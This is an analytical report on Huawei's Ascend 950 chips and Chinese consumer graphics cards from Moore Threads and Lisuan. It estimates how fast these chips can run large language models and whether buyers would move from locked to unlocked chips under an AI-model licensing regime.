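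Huawei designed the two versions of its Ascend 950 for different stages of running a model. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, said that the 950PR is for prefill and has cheaper, slower memory, while the 950DT is for decode and training. Either chip can run both stages, but the 950PR generates text more slowly.

### The chips on paper

Sources give the 950PR's memory as either 128 GB or 112 GB because the chip comes in two versions. Huawei's technical white paper lists both, according to Lockwood, who maintains a reference page on the Ascend series. One has 32 main computing cores and 128 GB of memory. The other has 28 cores and 112 GB, and Huawei uses it in the Atlas 350, the plug-in card it began selling in March 2026.

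The 950DT has also changed since Huawei announced it. In 2025, Xu promised 144 GB of memory, and the white paper still lists that version alongside one with 96 GB. But Huawei's product page for the Atlas 650E, a server with eight 950DTs, gives 96 GB per chip, and Huawei gives the same per-chip figure for a cabinet of 64. The server's total arithmetic speed, divided by eight, matches the speed of a 28-core chip, the slowest of the three grades in the white paper.

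The table below uses makers' specifications, with those for the 910C taken from Tom's Hardware. Nvidia often quotes doubled speeds that assume half the weights are zero, and the table gives the speeds without that doubling. A teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations a second.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (teraflops) | 4-bit speed (teraflops) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 800 | no native support | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
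| Ascend 950PR, 32 cores | 486 | 1,784 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR, 28 cores (Atlas 350) | 425 | 1,561 | 112 GB | 1.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT, fastest version | 547 | 2,007 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT in the Atlas 650E | 425 | 1,560 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | no native support | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | no native support | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 9,000 | 180 GB | 8.0 TB/s |

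Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 has more than five times the arithmetic speed of the 950DT in Huawei's server but only twice the bandwidth. Nvidia weakened the H20 for the Chinese market to satisfy US export rules, mostly by reducing its arithmetic speed. The H20 still has as much bandwidth as Huawei's best chip.

Huawei says the Atlas 350 is 2.87 times as fast as an H20 at 4-bit arithmetic. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody can verify this, because the H20 doesn't support 4-bit arithmetic natively. The H20 has almost exactly 2.87 times the memory bandwidth of the Atlas 350. The Huawei card should therefore process a long prompt faster than the H20 but generate the answer more slowly.

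Huawei's chips also use more power than Nvidia's for the same work. The Atlas 350 draws up to 600 watts, compared with up to 400 for the H20. The Atlas 650E draws at most 14.5 kilowatts, or about 1.8 kilowatts for each 950DT, including its share of the processors and fans. SemiAnalysis estimates about 2.2 kilowatts for a B200, but that includes data centre overheads, which Huawei's figure leaves out. A 950DT therefore uses roughly as much electricity as a B200 but delivers half the bandwidth.

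The lag is harder to estimate for other Chinese makers' chips. McGuire puts the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's best chip when he wrote, at 80 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. According to DIGITIMES, Iluvatar CoreX says its Tiangai 300 beats the H200 on selected measures, but those are the company's own results.

### The projected gap

McGuire wrote just after the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, a decision he opposed. He calculated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

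His comparison uses the roadmaps that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025 and assumes that both companies deliver what they announced. It compares each company's best chip at a given date by total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules. That measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does four times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 16 scores the same at both.

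The figures are advertised speeds, and McGuire argues that real tests would make Huawei look worse. He cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C delivers 60 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's H100.

For inference, how Huawei's 950 series compares with the older 910C depends heavily on the number format. McGuire points out that the 950 series scores below the 910C, and he takes this as a possible sign that Huawei is struggling to make advanced chips. The table shows the same decline at 16 bits, from 800 teraflops to 547 at most. But the 950 can calculate directly with 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, which can represent fractions. The 910C can calculate with 8-bit whole numbers but not directly with either floating-point format. Developers increasingly release models in these formats because the models then take up less memory. In an example TrendForce takes from Chinese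 media, a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. For running a 4-bit model, the 950DT is clearly an improvement on the 910C.

McGuire himself says bandwidth is often more important than processing performance for inference. He expected Huawei to have nothing better than the H200 on either measure until the Ascend 960 arrived at the end of 2027. Huawei now says one version, the 960DT, will be available in the first quarter of 2027. If it has twice the bandwidth of the 950DT, as Huawei promised in its 2025 roadmap, it will match the B200's 8 terabytes a second.

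The 17-fold gap is still good evidence about who will train the most capable models, but it is much weaker evidence about who can run a model that somebody else has trained.

### How fast could one user get an answer?

A simple formula gives an upper limit on how quickly a set of chips can write text for one user:

**tokens per second ≤ (number of chips × bandwidth per chip) ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)**

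The top line is how much data the chips can read from memory each second, and the bottom line is how much they have to read for each token. Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those the model uses for a particular token. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which most of the weights sit in separate blocks called experts. The model uses only a few experts for each token, but all the weights have to be in memory because the next token may need different ones.

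A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 37 billion of them active, takes up 500 GB at 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter. That is too large for one Atlas 350 card but fits on five. For each token, the chips read 37 billion × 0.5 bytes, or 18.5 GB. Each card reads 1.4 terabytes a second, so it raises the maximum speed by 1,400 ÷ 18.5, or about 76 tokens a second.

An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second and adds about 259 tokens a second. Four of them can hold the model.

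| Chip | Fewest chips that hold 500 GB | Limit per chip (tokens a second) | Limit for eight chips (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR (Atlas 350) | 5 | 76 | 605 |
| Ascend 910C | 4 | 173 | 1,384 |
| Ascend 950DT, 96 GB | 6 | 216 | 1,730 |
| Nvidia H20 | 6 | 216 | 1,730 |
| Nvidia H200 | 4 | 259 | 2,076 |
| Nvidia B200 | 3 | 432 | 3,459 |

Arithmetic speed hardly matters at these token rates. Each active parameter needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so a token takes about 74 billion operations. At 76 tokens a second, an Atlas 350 would use less than half a per cent of its 4-bit arithmetic speed. Even a 10,000-token prompt, which needs about 740 trillion operations, would take one card half a second at full speed. Real chips fall well short of full speed, but five or more cards would share the work.

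Memory size can be a bigger problem. DeepSeek's largest current-generation model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and needs at least 800 GB at 4 bits per parameter. The eight 950DTs in an Atlas 650E have 768 GB in total, so the model needs a second server. One server would have been enough with the 144 GB chips Huawei originally announced. Eight H200s, by comparison, have 1,128 GB.

### What the formula leaves out

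The formula assumes that every chip always reads weights at full speed, but chips that share a model have to stop and exchange results many times for each token. The experts a token needs may be concentrated on a few chips while the others wait. The chips also have to read the stored record of the conversation, so long conversations slow them down.

Speculative decoding can beat the limit. A small helper model or an extra part of the main model guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the guesses together. If the guesses are right, reading the weights once produces more than one token.

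One measurement gives some idea of how far actual speed can fall below the limit set by memory bandwidth. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports tests of DeepSeek's smaller V4 model on a server with four AMD MI250s, accelerators introduced in 2021. The model has 284 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active. Its experts use 4-bit weights and most of the rest uses 8-bit weights, so the chips read between 6.5 and 13 GB per token. The four accelerators have a combined bandwidth of about 13 terabytes a second, according to AMD's specifications, which puts the limit between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens a second. The server generated 88.6 tokens a second for one user, or between 4 and 9 per cent of the limit.

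If eight Atlas 350s did equally badly on the trillion-parameter model, they would write roughly 27 to 53 tokens a second. This is a rough guess, because the losses depend on the chip, the model and the software. Those speeds would be several times faster than most people read, but slow for an AI agent that writes long outputs while working on a task. At 27 tokens a second, 100,000 tokens would take about an hour.

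When 64 users shared the AMD server, its total output rose 15-fold to 1,327 tokens a second, or about 21 per user. Output rises because one reading of the weights can serve several users. This effect matters much more to a company selling access to a model, which depends on it to keep costs down, than to someone running a model for a small group.

### CANN and CUDA

An accelerator needs software that can use its speed. People who run models mostly use an inference engine, a program that loads the weights, schedules requests and passes the arithmetic to small routines written for a particular chip. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines. Nvidia and outside developers have worked for years on CUDA, Nvidia's platform, and new engine features usually appear there first.

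CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, supplies the routines, the compiler and the software that lets Ascend chips communicate with each other. vLLM runs on CANN through a separate plugin, vLLM-Ascend. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes the plugin as a fast-changing codebase that rewrites large parts of vLLM and only partly matches the features available on CUDA. On Nvidia chips, a compiler can produce new routines while a model runs. Yu found no equivalent for inference on Ascend, so operations missing from Huawei's library run in a slower mode.

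Yu's study is especially useful because it describes ordinary use by someone outside Huawei. It covers two jobs on one machine with 16 Ascend 910 devices. In the first, V4-Flash graded answers from 20 other language models, with tens of thousands of prompts for each. In the second, a version of V4-Flash that could also process images answered questions about pictures from two standard tests.

Both jobs eventually worked. The image model scored 57.8 per cent on one test and 48.0 per cent on the other, matching or exceeding the scores from its original software. This took 12 changes to the plugin's source code. Several faults appeared only when the model was split across the machine in a way the ordinary text version never used, so someone running a standard text model would probably run into fewer of them.

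Some of the faults were hard to notice. In one case the software passed damaged data from one group of chips to the next, and the model kept producing wrong output with no error message. Yu found such problems by comparing the output with that of a trusted version of the model, and a less careful user might have thought the model was poor.

The machine also crashed occasionally under heavy load because of memory errors in Huawei's routines. Yu ran a separate program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when it failed. Total speed peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests. At six, the queue grew and each stream slowed to about a fifth of its earlier speed. That would be a serious weakness in a commercial service with thousands of customers, but a small team could tolerate it.

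The study is limited because Yu did not run the same jobs on Nvidia hardware, tested one version of the plugin, and chose models that used its least mature parts. He expects later releases to fix many of the faults.

Huawei has been trying to make its platform easier to use. In 2025, Xu promised to publish most of CANN's source code by the end of the year and to open the interfaces to the rest. The 950 series also supports a programming style closer to what Nvidia developers use and can fetch data from memory in smaller pieces. Wccftech, a trade publication, reports that a newer version of the software, CANN Next, is one reason buyers find the 950PR more attractive than earlier Ascends, but that report is about demand and doesn't show how well the software works.

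### DeepSeek V4 on Ascend

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026. Within hours, Huawei said in a livestream that its 950PR and 950DT chips already supported the model, according to Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In* relays a report from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN that V4 also ran on two older Ascend families. Huawei had worked with DeepSeek before the release, and it said its chips had been used for part of V4-Flash's training.

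A chip that supports a model on launch day may still run it very slowly, as AMD's MI355X did with V4-Pro. SemiAnalysis tested the model on several chips from the day of its release. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report that vLLM and SGLang ran it on Nvidia chips immediately, mostly without major problems. It also ran on the MI355X, but each user got only one or two tokens a second. AMD's engineers then rewrote the slow routines and raised output more than 100-fold in 26 days. By then the MI355X was outperforming Nvidia's H200 in some settings.

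Even Nvidia's own inference engine, TensorRT-LLM, corrupted V4-Pro's output under default settings for over a week, until SemiAnalysis's engineers supplied a fix. Immature software is therefore a problem on every platform, though an Nvidia user could switch to another engine that worked.

AMD's quick recovery suggests that a chipmaker without CUDA can close much of a software gap within weeks when it cares about a particular model. Huawei has strong reason to care about DeepSeek's models. Shan and colleagues say that DeepSeek designed V4 partly for inference on Huawei's Ascend chips, and that Huawei's documentation demonstrated launch-day support.

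Huawei's software work for V4 carries over to modified versions of the model. If someone removes V4's safety training and publishes the new weights, the model's structure stays the same, so the software written for the original should run it. A licensing regime that withheld the modified version could not rely on poor software to keep it off Ascend chips. A leaked American model with an unfamiliar design would probably be harder to run, because someone would have to write and test the missing routines, perhaps without Huawei's help.

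DeepSeek was more cautious than Huawei at the launch, warning that V4-Pro's capacity would be limited until Huawei shipped large 950-based systems in volume in the second half of the year. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* reports that Pro cost up to 12 times as much as Flash, which DeepSeek blamed on a shortage of high-end computing power. The company expected to cut the price as Huawei's production grew, according to Fortune (2026). DeepSeek was describing a shortage of chips for a service with a very large number of users, and did not say that the chips were too slow to run the model.

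DeepSeek may soon use Huawei's Ascend chips for training as well as inference. DIGITIMES reported in November 2026 that the company plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Ascend 950s in 2027.

### Useful speed at a bearable cost

A chip from a maker outside the licensing regime undermines the regime if it runs a withheld model fast enough to be useful, at a price the user is willing to pay. This is a lower standard than matching Nvidia, which is a reasonable test for a company that sells access to models, because its customers can go to a cheaper rival.

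The same hardware rates very differently under the two standards. At Huawei's list price of about $37,000 for a 950DT card, eight cards would cost nearly $300,000, or about $200 a day over four years. Electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour would add about $35 a day if the server ran at full power. This leaves out the cost of the rest of the server, the building and the staff.

SemiAnalysis calculates that GB300s, Nvidia chips connected in racks of 72, can run V4-Pro for about 16 cents per million tokens of output while giving each user 50 tokens a second. The Huawei server would have to generate about 1.5 billion tokens a day, or more than 17,000 a second, to match that cost on a budget of $235 a day. The AMD server generated 1,327 a second with a much smaller model. A company renting out Ascends would probably struggle to compete with GB300s on price, unless its customers could not get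 Nvidia chips or its government subsidized it.

If twenty people shared the server to run a withheld model, each would pay about $12 a day. That is much more than an ordinary chatbot subscription, but a company, a government agency or a well-funded criminal group could afford it. A smaller model would cost less to run. At 4 bits, V4-Flash would need roughly 142 GB of memory or somewhat more, which two Atlas 350s could hold.

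On this test, Huawei's current chips are probably good enough for small-scale use of even very large models. The evidence is strongest for V4-Flash, which Yu ran successfully on older Ascends. It is weaker for trillion-parameter models on the 950 series, for which the speeds above are calculated limits and rough guesses. Yu concludes that the main burden of using Ascends is the engineering work, not the hardware. A group that owns the chips but has no one who can patch the software and check the output could have trouble getting reliable answers.

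## What can a private buyer get from these makers?

Anyone in China can order a Moore Threads graphics card online for about $225 and run a small open-weight model on it. Buyers elsewhere have less choice. Sellers on Alibaba have offered a Huawei card with 96 GB of memory, but it is slow and may not work in an ordinary PC.

These products matter to a licensing regime only if the regime also locks gaming cards. The CNAS proposal covers high-performance data-centre chips, so under it a private buyer could still buy an unlocked Nvidia or AMD gaming card at a computer shop.

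### Why a slow card can be worth having

Someone who runs models at home usually has one card, and any weights that don't fit in its memory have to stay in the computer's main memory, which slows the output badly. *RTX 5090, подвинься* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, gives the example of Qwen3.8-27B, which needs about 27 to 30 GB at 8 bits per parameter. Nvidia's top consumer card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB and can just hold it. A card with 64 GB, even one that generated text much more slowly than the RTX 5090, could hold a model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits, which the RTX 5090 can't.

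Memory bandwidth still limits the speed. A card that reads 448 GB a second can generate at most 32 tokens a second with a 14 GB model that uses all its weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models suit slow cards better because each token needs only some of the weights.

### Moore Threads' graphics cards

Zhang Jianzhong, who once ran Nvidia's business in China, founded Moore Threads. The company's best-known desktop card, the MTT S80, has 16 GB of memory with 448 GB/s of bandwidth and draws 255 watts, according to TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Moore Threads MTT S80 M2008 Graphics Card*. Moore Threads released it in November 2022 for 2,999 yuan (about $410), at first only bundled with an Asus motherboard. On 21 November 2026 the Chinese online shop JD.com was selling it for 1,499 yuan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Moore Threads' next 'Lushan' gaming GPU could pack a record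 64GB* (2026).

The S80 performed very badly in early gaming tests. Tom's Hardware's *Moore Threads MTT S80 GPU Escapes China, Gets Benchmarked* compared it with the GTX 1050 Ti, an old budget card from Nvidia. The S80 drew 142 watts on average, while the Nvidia card drew 60 and produced more than five times as many frames per watt. About a year later, the German publication ComputerBase found that the graphics built into AMD's Ryzen 7 8700G desktop processor beat the S80 by up to 90 per cent, as reported in TweakTown's *AMD's Ryzen 8000G with integrated Radeon graphics outperforms China's Moore Threads*.

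Much of the problem was the driver, the software that lets the operating system use the card. Moore Threads issued monthly updates and claimed in December 2025 that the S80 scored 3.4 times as high as at launch. A later card, the S90, beat Nvidia's RTX 4060 in earlier tests, according to *RTX 5090, подвинься*, which doesn't name the testers or give a price. These results are weak evidence of how well the cards run language models, because games rely on parts of the chip and driver that inference barely uses.

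Moore Threads plans to present its next gaming card, code-named Lushan, at its developer conference in Beijing on 29 December 2026. The S80's product manager has said Lushan will have more memory than any consumer card now on sale. The company had earlier promised four times the S80's memory, which Tom's Hardware calculated as 64 GB. Moore Threads has not confirmed that figure or announced a price or bandwidth.

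The company also claims that Lushan will have 15 times the S80's gaming performance and 64 times its AI performance. TweakTown lists the S80 at 14.4 teraflops, and 64 times that is about 920 teraflops, close to an H200's speed at 16 bits. A gaming card is unlikely to match an H200 at the same precision, so the company is probably comparing Lushan's speed in a low-precision number format with the S80's in a higher-precision one.

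### Where the company's money comes from

Moore Threads' revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1.736 billion yuan ($257 million), more than in all of 2025, according to Global Times (2026). The company attributed the growth to demand for AI and to sales of its Kuae computing clusters. Its flagship data-centre accelerator, the MTT S5000, is now selling in large numbers, with installations in Beijing, Wuxi and Hangzhou. The reported results don't divide revenue by product, but data-centre products probably account for most of it, given the company's explanation for its growth.

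OhmyNews (2026) estimates the S5000's memory bandwidth at about 1.5 TB/s, less than half that of Nvidia's H100. It also puts the S5000's 8-bit arithmetic at about a quarter of the H100's speed, but that comparison uses Nvidia's doubled figure. Without the doubling, the S5000 has about half the H100's speed on paper.

### How MUSA runs programs written for CUDA

Most AI software for graphics cards calls functions in CUDA. Moore Threads' MUSA has matching functions under its own names, so a developer can often convert a program by swapping the names and recompiling it. Moore Threads used this method to make its cards work with llama.cpp, a popular free program for running language models on ordinary computers. Ye, an engineer at the company, mapped llama.cpp's CUDA code to MUSA in *feat: Support Moore Threads GPU*. Ye also had to add support for a function that subtracts several small numbers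 at once.

The CUDA and MUSA versions of llama.cpp share most of their code, so later improvements to the CUDA version can run on Moore Threads' cards with little extra work. If a program depends on a function that MUSA lacks, someone still has to write that function.

Moore Threads makes much broader claims for its recent software. According to OhmyNews, version 5.1.0 of its development kit corresponds to CUDA 12.8 and supports all 3,194 operations in PyTorch, the toolkit that most AI developers use. The company says that most CUDA programs run unchanged, and that it had DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 working on the day each was released. These models are too large to fit on an S80, so owners of desktop cards gain little from that support.

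The main version of the SGLang inference engine now includes MUSA. This is better evidence of compatibility than Moore Threads' own figures because developers outside the company maintain SGLang. It doesn't show how fast any particular card runs.

In an earlier announcement, Moore Threads said that its cards ran DeepSeek models very well through Ollama, another program for running models locally. The company gave no speeds and no comparison with other hardware. Tom's Hardware wrote in *Moore Threads GPUs allegedly show 'excellent' inference performance with DeepSeek models* that the claim was impossible to evaluate and that the S80 was barely available outside China.

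### What an S80 owner has to do

The best account from a user is Foleosoft's *Index of /firmware/musa* (2026), a set of instructions and modified drivers for the S80. It shows that the card can run gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, through llama.cpp. It can also run ComfyUI, a program for generating images.

Moore Threads' official Linux drivers install only on Ubuntu, one of many versions of Linux, and tend to fail on kernels newer than 6.1, which dates from 2022. Foleosoft altered the drivers to remove the Ubuntu restriction and made a separate version for AI work that runs on much newer kernels. It could remove the restriction because Moore Threads had put that limit in software on the owner's computer. A restriction in signed firmware on the chip would be much harder to change.

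The owner then downloads a package of nearly 5 GB containing Moore Threads' version of PyTorch. When the package first starts, it prints a message that Moore Threads has failed. The owner has to copy a missing file into it and restart it before compiling llama.cpp with MUSA enabled.

The instructions limit gpt-oss-20b to 5,120 tokens of conversation, or roughly 4,000 English words, probably to save memory. ComfyUI needs an extra package that redirects calls meant for CUDA. The instructions also set it to calculate with 32-bit numbers, which take twice as much memory as the usual 16-bit ones.

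The S80's software also seems to be falling behind. Its package is version 4.2.0, while Foleosoft also hosts version 5.2.0 for the data-centre S5000. The company's claims about version 5.1.0 may therefore not apply to the card that private buyers can afford.

Foleosoft gives no speeds. The model has about 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion for each token, so at about 4 bits per parameter, the S80's bandwidth would allow at most roughly 200 tokens a second. The real speed is probably far lower, but even a tenth of the limit would be fast enough for comfortable reading.

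### The AI Cube and Lisuan's card

Moore Threads also sells a mini-PC, the AI Cube, for people who don't want to install a card. It has 32 GB of LPDDR5X memory, twice as much as the S80, but the operating system and other programs need some of it. The AI Cube measures about 13 centimetres on each side and comes with a 1 TB drive and a preinstalled AI assistant. MegaObzor gives its price as the equivalent of $1,620 and its AI speed as 50 trillion operations a second. Advance sales began on JD.com in June 2026. Neither MegaObzor nor OhmyNews reports its memory bandwidth or a timed run of a named model.

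Lisuan, a younger Chinese company, sells the LX 7G100 gaming card with 12 GB of memory. YugaTech's *Lisuan LX 7G100* lists it at about 3,299 yuan (roughly $480) and says JD.com sells it only in China. The card's bandwidth isn't listed, but its connection to memory is three-quarters as wide as the S80's, so at the same memory speed it would read 336 GB a second.

A Chinese reviewer tested the LX 7G100 on 13 games. In the results table in Tom's Hardware's *China's new homegrown gaming GPU flops in performance and price*, Nvidia's RTX 4060 produced about two to five times as many frames a second. The article's text contradicts the table, saying the RTX 4060 was 20 to 70 per cent faster. The LX 7G100 did at least run a wide range of modern games at launch, which earlier Chinese cards could not.

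A cheaper retail edition went on sale on 17 July 2026 at 2,688 yuan, or about $400. *国产LX 7G100显卡已卖近百块* (雪花, 2026) reported that most of the first buyers wanted to support Chinese graphics cards. Some compared the card favourably with Nvidia's RTX 4070, but in a test of 18 games it ran at only about two-thirds the speed of an RTX 3060. None of these tests included a language model. With 12 GB of memory, the card could hold only small or heavily compressed models.

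Lisuan may also have trouble making more. TSMC manufactures the chip, and the US rules of November 2026 would stop it from doing so.

### A Huawei card with 96 GB

The Atlas 300I Duo is the closest thing to a cheap card for large models. Hardware Corner's *Huawei’s Atlas 300I Duo offers 96GB VRAM for local LLMs under $1500* (2025) reports Alibaba prices of roughly $1,500 to $2,000 in August 2025, before shipping and import fees. The card draws only 150 watts and fits in one slot, so a buyer could put several in one machine.

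Its two processors each read memory at 204 GB/s, less than a quarter of the bandwidth of an RTX 3090. Hardware Corner says the two bandwidths don't combine during inference. That is hard to reconcile with the early result it reports of about 15 tokens a second with Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. At 4 bits the model takes up 16 GB, and one processor could read it, once for each token, fewer than 13 times a second. The test may have used both processors, a more compressed version of the model, or several requests at once.

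A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would need 35 GB, which would fit easily on the card. The card would generate at most 6 tokens a second with one processor, or 12 tokens a second with both. Two cards would have 192 GB, enough in theory to hold DeepSeek's V4-Flash at 4 bits, but Huawei's software might not run that model on this card.

Installation is the bigger obstacle for a private buyer. Huawei built the Atlas 300I Duo for servers and desktop motherboards that use its own Kunpeng processors, and the card can be hard to get working in a typical PC. It doesn't support Windows. An owner who gets it running on Linux can use ordinary model files, because llama.cpp supports Huawei's CANN software.

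### What the alternatives cost

The table compares these products with cards a buyer could get from Nvidia and AMD. The bandwidths for the Nvidia and AMD cards come from their makers' specifications.

| Product | Memory | Bandwidth | Price | Price per GB | Sold outside China? | Language model reported to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads MTT S80 | 16 GB | 448 GB/s | $225 (Nov 2026) | $14 | barely | gpt-oss-20b, no speed given |
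| Moore Threads AI Cube | 32 GB | not reported | $1,620 (2026) | $51 | not reported | none named |
| Moore Threads Lushan | 64 GB, unconfirmed | not announced | not announced | – | not announced | – |
| Lisuan LX 7G100 | 12 GB | about 336 GB/s, inferred | $400 (July 2026) | $33 | no | none |
| Huawei Atlas 300I Duo | 96 GB | 204 GB/s per processor | $1,500–2,000 (Aug 2025) | $16–21 | through Alibaba | Qwen3 32B, about 15 tokens a second |
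| Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | 448 GB/s | over $700 (Nov 2026) | over $44 | yes | most that fit |
| AMD RX 9070 XT | 16 GB | 640 GB/s | from $920 (Nov 2026) | $58 | yes | most that fit |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | from $6,599 (Nov 2026) | $206 | yes | most that fit |

Buyers in November were paying more than three times the RTX 5090's recommended price of $1,999. The RTX 5060 Ti launched at $429 in 2025 and now costs more than $700 on Amazon's US site, according to eTeknix's *AMD Radeon Takes the Lead Over Nvidia in US GPU Sales*. The 5060 Ti has the same amount of memory and bandwidth as the S80, which costs a third as much in China. For the higher price, an Nvidia buyer mostly gets faster arithmetic and software that works without modified drivers.

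A buyer who needs a lot of memory can also look for second-hand or altered hardware. Some Chinese shops rebuild Nvidia's RTX 4090 with 48 GB, and one listing in September 2026 offered an RTX 5090 with 96 GB for $3,888. That is well below the price of an unaltered RTX 5090, which is a good reason to be wary of the listing. In 2025, Hardware Corner found mini-PCs with AMD processors for about $1,700, with 128 GB of shared memory that was faster than the Atlas's. All of these would compete with the outside makers' products as long as unlocked versions remained available.

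### The memory shortage

Moore Threads and Huawei could attract private buyers by pairing a slow chip with a lot of memory, but memory has become expensive for every maker. AI data centres are absorbing much of the supply. Jon Peddie of Jon Peddie Research, which tracks graphics-card sales, said in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026) that higher memory and component costs had pushed prices beyond what many buyers would pay.

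The Atlas's price dates from before the worst of the shortage, and a new card with 96 GB would probably cost much more now. The S80 became cheaper over the same period, perhaps because sellers are clearing old stock, so its price is a poor guide to what Lushan will cost. A 64 GB card would cost about $900 at the S80's price per gigabyte and over $13,000 at the RTX 5090's. Even at $5,000, Lushan would have twice the RTX 5090's memory for less money, if Moore Threads could get enough memory to make it in quantity.

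### How small these makers are at retail

Manufacturers shipped 11.2 million desktop graphics cards worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, down 9.9 per cent from the previous quarter, according to Jon Peddie Research. Centrum.cz's *Grafické karty jsou pro hráče už příliš drahé* (2026), citing the same research, reports that Nvidia had 89 per cent of the market, AMD about 9 per cent and Intel the rest. In the second quarter, Nvidia had about 90 per cent, AMD 8 and Intel 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* (2026).

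Those three companies account for almost the entire total, so the Chinese makers either have a tiny share or are not counted. Moore Threads' revenue gives a rough upper limit on its card sales. If all of its revenue in the first half of 2026 had come from S80s at 1,499 yuan each, it would have sold about 1.2 million cards, less than 5 per cent of the 24.3 million desktop cards shipped worldwide in those six months. The true number must be far smaller because the company also sells data-centre products.

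Lisuan's first sales were smaller still. By 20 July, three days after the retail edition of the LX 7G100 went on sale, the shop's counter showed 79 sold. Manufacturers were shipping about 120,000 desktop cards a day that quarter.

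## Would buyers leave locked chips for unlocked ones?

Most buyers would probably keep buying locked chips if the control blocked only a few dangerous models. A control that allowed only approved models would give hobbyists and some companies a reason to switch to unlocked chips, and a government that feared losing its licences might switch under either kind of control. No locked chips are on sale, so the closest case is China's rejection of Nvidia's H20 and H200 accelerators, which was the government's decision and often went against the wishes of Chinese companies.

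### When switching pays

A buyer gains by moving to an unlocked chip when:

**value of the uses the control blocks > loss from slower or dearer hardware + cost of moving software**

A blocked use is worth what the buyer would pay to get it back, but replacing the hardware may not be the cheapest way to do that. A company could apply for approval of its model, rent an unlocked chip for a few hours, or run the model on an old card. If approval costs $5,000, the company has no reason to spend $50,000 on different hardware.

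The hardware loss includes price, speed, electricity and the wait for delivery. A lock would reduce this loss if it made locked chips more expensive, but the effect would probably be small. CSIS estimates that location checks would cost Nvidia under $1 million for a firmware update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers that time the chips' replies. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, so even $12.5 million a year comes to about $2 a chip. An execution control would cost more, since someone would also have to review and approve models.

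Moving software to different chips is a bigger expense. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* calls it a significant engineering problem that developers can overcome. Its main examples are Anthropic, which first trained its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs and has since moved most of its computing to other chips, and Google DeepMind, which now trains its Gemini models on Google's own chips.

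Those companies could spread the cost of rewriting software over a very large number of chips. If the rewrite costs $200,000, that is $25,000 a chip for a server with eight accelerators but $20 a chip for a data centre with 10,000. A small buyer depends on someone else adapting the software and publishing it, as Moore Threads did with llama.cpp.

### Five buyers and two kinds of control

The table applies the condition to five buyers over four years, using illustrative amounts rather than estimates. A narrow control blocks only a few dangerous models and their close variants, while a broad control allows only models on an approved list to run.

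| Buyer | Value of uses blocked by a narrow control | Value of uses blocked by a broad control | Loss from worse hardware | Cost of moving software | Does switching pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamer with one card | $0 | $0 | $300 | $100 | no |
| Hobbyist who runs modified models on one card | $0 | $1,500 | $500 | $500 | only if the control is broad |
| Company with 8 accelerators | $0 | $100,000 | $160,000 | $200,000 | no |
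| Cloud operator with 1,000 accelerators | $0 | $12 million | $20 million | $2 million | not for all of them |
| Foreign government with 1,000 accelerators | $50 million | $100 million | $20 million | $2 million | yes |

Gamers would lose nothing under either control, as long as the approved list includes the small AI models that many games use to sharpen their graphics. Switching to an unlocked card from Moore Threads or Lisuan would only make their games run worse.

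Whether the hobbyist would switch to unlocked chips depends on how broad the control is. He may download a model that a stranger adapted last week, or adapt one himself every few days. If locked chips ran only models on an approved list, they would probably block the stranger's model, because nobody is likely to apply for its approval. A narrow control would still let him run nearly all of his models.

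The company also adapts models, perhaps by training one on its own documents, but it can plan ahead and pay for approval. The $100,000 covers four years of fees and delays. If approval took months, that figure could easily exceed the $360,000 cost of switching, and the company would leave too.

A cloud operator could replace only some of its chips. Suppose the customers who want unapproved models need only 100 of its 1,000 accelerators and account for the whole $12 million. Buying 100 unlocked chips would cost the operator about $2 million because the hardware is worse, plus $2 million for software work, so the $12 million would easily cover the switch. The operator would have to be in a country that allowed this, but its customers could be anywhere with an internet connection, unless other governments stopped them from renting.

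The government in this example wants the models a narrow control is meant to withhold, such as one unusually good at breaking into computer networks, so it would switch to unlocked chips under either control. If it only wanted chips for its hospitals and tax offices, its position would be closer to the company's.

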